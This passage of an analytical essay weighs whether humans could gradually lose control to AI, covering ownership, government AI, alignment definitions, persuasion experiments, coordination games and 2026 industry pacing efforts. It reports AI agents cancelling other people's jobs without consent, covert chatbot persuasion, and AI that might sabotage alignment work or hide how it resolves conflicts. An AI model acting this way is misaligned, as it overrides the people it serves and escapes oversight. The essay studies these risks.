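AI could also direct wealth without owning any. In Davidson's pessimistic scenario, the AI that investors need in order to compete diverts more than 99 percent of the value to its own purposes, even though the investors might own the entire economy on paper. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* made a similar point about Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name although he has little say over it. The arithmetic therefore has to count wealth by who directs it, because ownership statistics could look reassuring for decades while effective control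 passed to AI.

### Property and the state

Shares are valuable only while someone enforces the owner's claim to them. The same author told Davidson that people in the United States and Britain see property rights as very stable, even though those rights depend on the state. The author added that living on capital or redistributed taxes would make people rely on the state even more. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. A second critic answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn money, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

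This is a good argument about ordinary people, but large owners don't live on wages now. Their risk is that the government seizes their property. A government that seizes a car factory today may lose the managers and engineers who make it worth having. If AI ran the factory, it might keep producing cars under any owner, so the government would lose less by seizing it. But the rulers would then gain what the owners had lost, which would concentrate power unless the rulers had lost control of the state.

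Duvenaud also expects that pressure on owners will build slowly. Property taxes already push some elderly people out of houses that are larger than they need. He imagines a distant future in which ten or a hundred people live in luxury on an acre of land, and the rest of society considers them "criminally decadent" because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings.

The formula for wealth shares shows how this might happen without confiscation. Suppose a family pays 2 percent of its income in tax on its land. If the value of the land, and so the tax, grows 15 points a year faster than the family's income, the tax will take all of that income after ln(50)/0.15, or about 26 years. By then the family may be richer than ever, but it has to sell the land. This comes closer to the story Roger wanted, because people who lose relative wealth also lose something they need. But it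 assumes that legislators leave the tax unchanged for 26 years while voters lose their homes. Duvenaud himself said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting some small rent forever.

### Shareholders who direct very little

Millidge argues that owners may lose control long before they lose their capital. Managers know the company and depend on it, while an investor with shares in hundreds of firms has little reason to study any of them. Millidge says investors can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. Even that might become difficult if the managers were AI systems that worked faster and knew more.

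Owners have long had this problem. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means classified 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside banking as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. Yet shareholders kept receiving profits, and large American companies now pay out more than a trillion dollars a year through dividends and share buybacks. This supports Roger and Davidson, since it shows that people can collect a great deal of money for generations with almost no say in how companies are run.

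Human managers have reasons to pay shareholders. Courts can punish managers who steal, a buyer can take over a badly run company and sack its board, and a firm that cheats its investors will struggle to raise money. Most top managers also own shares. An AI manager might own none, and a firm that financed its growth from its own profits wouldn't need new investors. Owners would then depend mainly on the courts and on AI that had learned to serve them.

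Profits also give owners a kind of control that Millidge underrates. A shareholder who can't change what a steelmaker does can still use her dividends to buy a newspaper, fund a candidate or start a rival firm. Her spending changes events as long as the people or AI systems she pays do what she wants.

Not all owners are weak. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer studied large companies in 27 wealthy economies in 1999 and found that a family or the state usually controlled them, except where the law protected small shareholders well. A founder with most of the votes can replace the board, which can then replace the managers or their AI. Small shareholders have so little control now that they would lose the least if shareholders lost control.

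Some shareholder voting already involves AI. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm decided to stop using proxy advisers in the United States (Reuters, *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, 2026). These firms recommend how big investors should vote at company meetings. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ will manage the voting, analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

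People at the bank still have formal authority over the votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's undated *Global Proxy Voting Guidelines* assign responsibility to a human administrator who works with portfolio managers and the bank's specialists in shareholder oversight. Their effective control depends on how many of Proxy IQ's recommendations they examine. If each meeting involved ten votes and each vote took ten minutes to consider, reviewing them all would take 5,000 hours a year, or roughly three full-time employees. A company that manages more than $7 trillion could easily afford that, so if its staff merely approve the recommendations, competition won't have forced them to.

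JPMorgan's clients had long since delegated these voting decisions. In *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, the communications consultant Richard Torrenzano (2026) warns that the bank may be replacing proxy advisers as the gatekeeper. He would like funds to let investors vote their own shares. But only 8 percent of the funds run by BlackRock offer this, and many individual shareholders never vote. In September 2025 American regulators approved a programme that lets individual shareholders vote automatically as the board recommends. For now, the new software gives more influence to one of the world's largest banks, and shareholders who sign up for automatic voting give their influence to the managers they are supposed to oversee.

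## Whether rulers and executives keep control of AI that follows orders

JPMorgan's voting software could follow the bank's instructions perfectly and still do little for the clients whose shares it votes. Similarly, a tax ministry's AI might obey the minister, the law or the ministry as an organisation, and these can conflict. Davidson expects leaders to stay in charge, but this depends on AI that serves the leaders themselves.

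### The president, the law or the organisation

In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, presented Davidson with a dilemma. If the US government's AI systems serve the state in general, no human will have any real power over the state, and officials will just approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve a particular person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight.

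He also doubts that a few dozen people control the big states and companies today. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the organisation. A chief executive who lost interest in profit might soon lose her job, and the people who set up her company's AI would have the same reason to make it put the company's interests ahead of hers.

Kulveit's two cases leave out AI that obeys the law. Civil servants in a democracy generally obey whoever holds an office, but only within the powers of that office, and an AI could do the same.

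| Whom the AI obeys | "Audit my rival's taxes", without legal grounds | "Cut this ministry's budget by a fifth", with the legislature's approval |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Does it | Does it |
| The law | Refuses | Does it |
| The ministry | Does it if the ministry gains | Stalls, or forecasts disaster |

If an AI obeys the law, the president, judges and legislators each keep effective control over whatever the law lets them decide. The rubber-stamping that Kulveit fears is most likely when the AI serves the ministry instead. But laws are vague, and an AI that interprets them thousands of times a day makes much of the policy itself. Courts could correct its decisions if judges had time to examine them and didn't rely on the same AI to do so.

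### Whether leaders could change the AI's goals

Davidson asked what would make government AI favour the state over its leaders, and why those leaders wouldn't foresee this and adjust the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

Rulers and executives might keep control of AI that follows orders, but organisations also pursue aims that aren't in their charters. Ministries defend their budgets and hide their mistakes. An AI that learned its job from a ministry's past decisions could pick up these habits along with the official aims.

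Davidson's reply about adjusting the goals works only if somebody has the authority to adjust them. If the president can do it alone, he already has the personal AI described in Kulveit's second case. If he needs the legislature and the courts, he must both see the danger and persuade people who may benefit from the current arrangement. The reply is therefore more convincing about leaders as a group, if they can agree, than about any one of them.

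The dilemma is also weaker for some companies than for states. A founder with most of the votes, unlike a hired chief executive, has the right to tell her company's AI to pursue her own plans, within the limits that protect other shareholders.

### The company that supplies the AI

Commercial AI models also answer to the company that built them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI wants them to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

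*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of whose intent its models should follow. OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build products on the models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

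If a ministry built its software on such a model, the ministry would be the developer and the minister would be a user. She could order her officials to change the ministry's instructions, but none of them could change OpenAI's boundaries. In this respect, an AI company's executives have more control over a government's AI than its ministers do. A large state could negotiate its own terms or train its own model, but a small one might have to accept the vendor's terms.

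OpenAI wants its models to follow orders. *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, states that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that its models should not pursue this goal autonomously. It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This supports Davidson's assumption that developers will try to build obedient AI, although a published intention doesn't guarantee that the training works.

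### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". The government appeared to have given an AI one of its highest offices.

When Albania's president approved the cabinet, however, Diella was not on the list. The German broadcaster DW reported that the decree made Rama responsible for establishing and running the virtual minister. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* describes the decree in similar words. It also quotes a critic who said that politicians take responsibility for their decisions, but worried that people would treat the machine as perfect and beyond challenge. That could increase a prime minister's power, since he could blame an unpopular contract on a machine he controlled.

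A state agency called AKSHI oversees Diella. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that AKSHI's director and deputy director faced charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Prosecutors had not indicted anyone at that point, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. According to the Albanian Council of Ministers' website, Rama introduced a new director to the agency's staff in person.

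On this evidence, people directed Diella throughout. Rama had the formal authority and officials at AKSHI ran the system, so Albania is not an example of leaders losing control to AI. It does show that a title is poor evidence of who decides. If Diella ever chose the winners of tenders, the people who set its criteria would have the power, and the public might not know who they were.

### How British kings lost their power

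Kulveit asked Davidson why formal power should continue to bring real power, and gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the king's name. Its predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century, when kings had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money.

A commenter disputed the idea that royal power had quietly slipped away. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, James II tried again and lost his throne, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. In the commenter's account, only then did British kings peacefully give up the rest of their powers when Parliament asked. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the others surrendering without a fight, which is much closer to the traditional picture of an AI takeover.

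Historians give some support to both accounts. Steve Pincus, in *1688* (2009), describes the revolution against James II as violent, popular and divisive, and rejects the old story that it was bloodless. The Bill of Rights that followed in 1689 made it illegal for the Crown to raise money without Parliament's consent. So in Kulveit's own example, kings lost control of taxation after a civil war and a revolution.

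Much of British monarchs' remaining influence faded gradually. In a 1947 article on the waning influence of the Crown, the historian Archibald Foord traced how administrative reforms from about 1780 took away the jobs and pensions that had bought support in Parliament. In 1834, William IV replaced a government he disliked, but the new one failed to win a majority and fell within months. No British monarch has tried to replace a government this way since.

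British monarchs kept their titles for centuries after losing effective control, so a president's signature on decrees drafted by AI wouldn't prove that he governs. But the monarchs lost power to ministers and members of Parliament, who had interests of their own and were willing to fight for them. An AI that follows orders has no interests of its own to fight for. If ministers used it to push a president aside, the ministers would be in charge. British history therefore supports the idea that some members of an elite can lose power to others, but it offers much less support for the idea that all of them can lose it to AI.

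Kings gave up power quietly after they had learned that they could lose a fight with Parliament. A president whose army still obeyed him would have much less reason to give way.

### What each side means by "aligned"

Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or leave a few humans in power. Kulveit disagrees if "aligned" means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He accepts that his argument needs misaligned AI if "aligned" means something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

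They disagree about substance as well as wording. Davidson replied that even with AI of the weaker kind, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. He was less sure about the case where an AI resolves conflicts between people's wishes badly and hides it.

Kulveit's definition mentions the developer, though, while Davidson's argument is about leaders. Suppose the purchasing AI does what its vendor wants and follows the company's purchasing rules, but presents its plans in a form that the chief executive can't question. The AI is aligned with the vendor and perhaps with the company, but not with her. Kulveit could call this a loss of control despite aligned AI, while Davidson could call the same case misalignment.

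A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought the argument was hardly weaker for requiring misaligned AI, because today's systems aren't aligned. The co-author also worried that people might knowingly build power-seeking AI and hand power to it even if they could build something safer. In that case elites would choose to give up control, and technical progress in making AI obedient wouldn't prevent it.

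The argument about elites therefore requires AI that fails to serve the people at the top, but that AI needn't disobey everyone. It could faithfully serve their organisation instead. Every member of the elite would lose control, however, only if nobody could redirect the organisation.

### Whether partly aligned AI would stay that way

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power. He doubts this condition would last. Over the years it would take people to lose power, they could have millions of AI systems work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans. If the systems were good enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next one better. If they were too misaligned to help, they would either sabotage the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI, or do it badly, which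 people would probably notice.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what this argument needs. Let m be the share of decisions in which an AI departs from what its principal wants. Repairs require both faults to fix and faithful AI to fix them, so suppose each generation removes k·m·(1 − m). Suppose also that each generation takes on harder tasks, which add new faults c. Then

next m = m − k·m·(1 − m) + c

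With k = 0.5 and c = 0.08, repairs and new faults balance at m = 0.2 and m = 0.8. An AI that starts between these values improves towards 0.2, and one that starts below 0.2 gets worse towards that level. One that starts above 0.8 gets worse with each generation and never recovers. This result is consistent with Davidson's view that a halfway state such as m = 0.5 doesn't last. But the improving AI settles at 0.2, where it still departs from its principal's wishes in a fifth of its decisions. It would reach zero only if harder tasks stopped creating new faults. If c rose above 0.125, repairs would never keep up with new faults, and even a well-aligned AI would deteriorate.

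Davidson raised this possibility himself, suggesting that alignment might become harder as AI grew more intelligent and its work more complex, so that even millions of AI researchers wouldn't be enough. His argument gives a good reason to expect movement away from the middle, but a ruler can't tell from it how reliable his AI will be when the movement stops. The danger to him would depend largely on which decisions the AI still got wrong. Occasional errors in small purchases would hardly threaten him, but a few in the advice he gets about his own security might.

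### Advice that leaders would rather not hear

An AI could also do everything a ruler or executive asks and still leave them worse off, because they ask for the wrong things. The AI researcher Steve Byrnes calls this the "conservation of wisdom".

He argues that an AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack. The commenter who asked Davidson about leaders' bad advisers was citing Byrnes's examples.

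Byrnes thinks people can end up ruined even with a properly aligned AI, because their preferences conflict. A president may want to survive politically for ten years and also want nobody to question his war. An AI can respect the second wish at the expense of the first, and still be following his preferences when he loses power. Byrnes is responding to the more hopeful argument that people will ask their AI for warnings and act on them, so anyone who ends up ruined can't have had a properly aligned AI.

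Developers could make the AI give more weight to the wishes the president would endorse on reflection. The extra wisdom would then come from the developers, and the AI would be steering him towards views he doesn't yet hold. Byrnes points out that this is in tension with the aim of keeping humans in control, but he also thinks "not in control" may be an exaggeration, and he remains undecided.

OpenAI's new Model Spec is meant to avoid both problems. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model should point out consequences a user has overlooked and help him reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as his actual decision. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people who are being idiots and then let them be idiots. A president advised by such an AI would get the warning Davidson counts on, but could still ignore it.

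### How far AI could change a leader's mind

Leaders who do listen to AI face the opposite danger, that it will shape what they want. Byrnes notes that when a choice has both good and bad consequences, an AI can change a person's preference by drawing attention to one or the other. As a current example without AI, Kulveit told Davidson that anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that ideas that badly harmed their believers would tend to lose influence as those believers did.

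The best experimental evidence on AI's persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the canvasser study mentioned earlier. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first experiment, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

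Speed and volume seem to explain the advantage. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate. In the donation experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

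Among participants whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that a single conversation with an AI would have little lasting effect on a leader's opinions, but an AI adviser might sustain the effect by repeating its case daily.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether repeated persuasion by a chatbot changes people's political views. They recruited registered voters from three American states and had them use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. They then assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly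 persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, these correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot found few openings to discuss basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it. But this doesn't fully explain the small effect, because users whose earlier conversations suggested more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and became less willing to keep using it.

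A president could be easier to persuade than these voters in some ways and harder in others. He asks his AI about policy all day, which gives it many chances to influence him, and he asks for long, detailed arguments of the kind that worked best in both studies. But he has rivals who gain from exposing bad advice, staff who can compare one system's answers with another's, and strong opinions. Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Neither experiment tested a leader, or an AI that tried to change someone's aims over years. Hackenburg's result with the slowed-down AI suggests that a president who worries about being talked into things could take the easy precaution of insisting on short briefings and taking his time over them.

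## Whether a small number of leaders can agree to hold back

A president who takes his time over his AI's advice may still have to delegate more to AI than he wants to, because a rival state is delegating more. He could avoid this if he and his rivals agreed on limits. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this would be easy, because few states and companies would have to take part and governments can regulate the companies. The leaders also deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival who cheats, and all of them want to stay in charge. Truthful AI could also help them reach an agreement.

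Davidson thinks the leaders are very likely in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating once, but both do better over many rounds if neither cheats. Whether they keep to an agreement depends on how much a cheater gains before the other side responds, and on whether the response comes too late.

### When cheating pays

In a model with invented payoffs, two powers decide every year whether to hold back on AI or race. Each gets 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 5 that year, and the other side races from then on. With probability q, this response comes too late, and the first racer stays ahead and gets 5 every year forever. Otherwise, both race forever and each gets 1 a year.

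Each side values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, where a δ close to 1 means that it is patient. Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth

5 + δ·(5q + 1 − q)/(1 − δ)

Holding back is worth at least as much as cheating if

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − q))

| Chance that a cheat stays ahead for ever (q) | Patience needed to hold back (δ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
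| 0.5 or more | No amount is enough |

At q = 0.5, a leader who cheats has an even chance of getting 5 or 1 a year afterwards. That averages 3, the same as holding back, and the cheat also gains an extra 2 in the first year. Even a very patient leader would therefore expect to gain by cheating, because the later years are worth the same on average either way.

Having few players who deal with each other repeatedly is therefore enough to sustain an agreement only if the others can catch up with one who cheats. They usually can in a trade dispute, where a government can match a rival's tariff within weeks. In AI, a lead of a few months might become permanent if the leader's systems built better systems faster than anyone else's. People who expect organisations to take decades to absorb AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, should think a permanent lead is unlikely and be more hopeful about agreements.

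Leaders may also be less patient than their countries. A leader who has a 20 percent chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a δ of at most 0.8. That is too low if q is 0.4. Inspections would help, because a round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond. If inspectors cut that time from a year to a month, the same leader's δ per round would rise to 0.98. A month's head start is also less likely to become permanent than a year's.

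The calculation assumes that the winner keeps what he wins. Suppose his own AI has an even chance of taking it from him, so that staying ahead is worth 2.5 a year on average instead of 5. At q = 0.5, he would then hold back if his δ were at least 0.62. Even a selfish leader who thinks he can win the race therefore has a reason not to run it, if he believes he might lose control of what he builds. If leaders believe the pessimists' warnings, those warnings could make the pessimists' prediction less likely to come true.

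### Who gets the larger share

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to Davidson that cooperation usually leads to bargaining, and there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains. In the example each side gets 3, but they could instead agree on 4 and 2.

If δ is 0.9 and a cheat can never stay ahead, each side needs at least 1.4 a year to prefer the agreement to cheating. Many divisions of the total of 6 would then last, and each side would push for a larger share. If q is 0.4, each side needs at least 2.84, so the shares must be almost equal, and even a division into 3.2 and 2.8 would collapse. Leaders therefore have less room to bargain when cheating is more dangerous.

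The United States and China would face this problem immediately. Freezing AI development now would preserve the American lead, and waiting until China caught up would end it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese negotiator might well think this offers China the smaller share.

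Some leaders might also knowingly give up later control in exchange for wealth and power now. The same co-author pointed out that each leader who does so makes it harder for the others to refuse, because they need power now to have any later. One very short-sighted leader could therefore ruin an agreement among patient ones.

### How Davidson thinks an agreement could fail

Davidson's pessimistic scenario has about twenty leading AI companies and rival blocs such as the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East. He suggests that elites in this scenario wouldn't agree to stop because hundreds of people would have to take part, including senior laboratory staff, company owners and officials. The checks and balances of democracies would make agreement harder still. If each of twenty companies independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of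 them did would be 36 percent. For three companies it would be 86 percent.

These people would also have only a weak selfish reason to agree. They would expect AI to spend most of the world's future resources on things no human values, but they wouldn't expect to die. Many would have adopted beliefs that justify what they were already doing, such as that this outcome is no real loss or that nobody can prevent it. Some would consider their rivals so wicked that they would refuse a deal that benefited both sides. Davidson compares this to the conflicts between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine.

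Even willing governments might not be able to trust each other's AI. To confirm that a Chinese system would keep a promise, an American system would have to inspect its code and all its training data for anything faked or hidden. China would refuse, fearing that the American system would pass what it learned to the US government. China might allow the inspection if it could check the American system first, but the United States would refuse that check for the same reason. The governments could instead hand their military power to an AI that enforced the agreement, but Davidson expects people to be wary of this.

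Davidson accepts that coordination might be hard, but he expects fewer people to hold power than in this scenario. He remains puzzled about why Trump, Xi and the heads of AI companies couldn't coordinate once they realised what was happening. Having fewer parties would solve the problem of numbers, but even two countries would face the problem with inspections. A limit on computing power might avoid that problem, because inspectors would count chips rather than judge an AI's intentions. They would still have to find every large data centre and tell whether the chips were training new models or running old ones.

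### What AI companies did in 2026

Davidson's few dozen people have already begun to discuss holding back. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). They wrote in their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. These industry leaders thus described their own position much as Kulveit and colleagues do.

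In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

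Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the repeated game, the evaluators would shorten the time a company could cheat unnoticed. The second step needs government support because some agreements between companies are legally difficult. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a court might see an agreement to release weaker models in much the same way.

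The essay appeared on a Saturday, and by Monday leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among the backers. This supports Davidson's view that only a few people need to agree and that they can see the danger, though chief executives risk little by backing a slowdown that hasn't started.

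Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. The one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but Trump called it only "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu summed up its terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord might make cheating on a slowdown easier to notice, but it doesn't define what would count as cheating.

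### What a six-week delay achieves

In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Such rules might protect the leaders, since everyone else would have to wait too. But a company will resist holding back if it expects to lose its position by doing so, so any limit that lasts will probably suit the leading companies to some extent. Whether it also keeps out new competitors depends on how legislators write it.

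Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on that post, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to making them safe.

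The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Continued research also means that Anthropic probably gives up less than six weeks of its lead, so the delay may be less of a sacrifice than it sounds, as well as less useful.

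Longer waits that applied to every improvement would slow progress more. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. The group expects that rule, if it were in force throughout the period of fastest progress, to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are all uncertain because they come from a model of events that nobody has observed.

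Amodei estimates that American models are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases. A waiting period in the United States alone could therefore use up much of that lead, but probably not all of it. Lifland thinks making very capable AI safe will require slowing down for many years, which the United States can't risk without an agreement with China. He and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. In July, the group had proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

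Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland's group would also resume development if China seemed determined to race, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. Both positions make sense if the first country to build such AI may stay ahead forever (a high q in the game). Besides the pause, they disagree about how much the United States can achieve by slowing down alone. Lifland understands Amodei to think that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risks very small, which Lifland's group doubts.

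Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to hold back alone. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a November statement cited this decision when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front. The November delay shows that a leading company can still manage a short pause.

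Amodei thinks competition can spread caution, and calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in these practices. This seems plausible for testing or publishing risk reports, which are a small burden compared with losing a good researcher. It is a weaker reason to expect companies to slow down, since a company that falls behind may lose researchers too.

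Company leaders could also come to believe whatever lets them continue, as they do in Davidson's scenario. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That belief is convenient for someone who runs an AI company, though that doesn't make it false. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but the company would be making that decision with a stake in the outcome.

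### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel when they met at the White House in September, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each government would use it to alert the other to serious incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

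Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told an interviewer the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, and Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time, as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

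The promise suggests that both leaders want people to stay in command, as Davidson assumes. But neither side could easily detect a violation, because a rival can't tell from outside whether an officer studied a target or just tapped a screen to approve it. Neither government has announced a limit on how fast it will develop AI.

The alert channel could help a future agreement survive, though it doesn't limit anything either. In the repeated game, one act of cheating, or an accident that looks like cheating, makes both sides race for ever. With a 10 percent chance of such a false alarm each year, the agreement would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. If a telephone call could clear up nine in ten of these alarms, the chance would rise to about 90 percent. The call works only if each side believes the other's explanation, which again depends on being able to check it.

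### Whether AI would help leaders agree

Davidson hopes that AI will make coordination easier. Duvenaud expects it to help somewhat, but told 80,000 Hours that AI would also strengthen the forces that push society towards outcomes nobody wants, and that it wasn't clear which effect would be stronger.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well AI agents coordinate when each serves a different person. They built 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for something scarce, such as computing time, clinic appointments or space in a shared food order. In some runs a single agent served everyone, and in others each person had their own agent, with or without a way for the agents to message one another.

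In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers asked agents to run jobs overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could exchange messages and 7 percent when they could not. Many agents in large teams did nothing. When teams of one OpenAI model grew from 4 agents to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between four and seven times per run on average, while those using Opus 5 never did.

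Many of these failures had little to do with conflicting interests. When agents arranged a group order or booking, one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Somebody nearly always sent this request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent saw it before committing in only about half to two-thirds of cases. When the researchers reran failed attempts and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without the block. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from about 71 to 95 percent, above the 84 percent of a single agent without those instructions.

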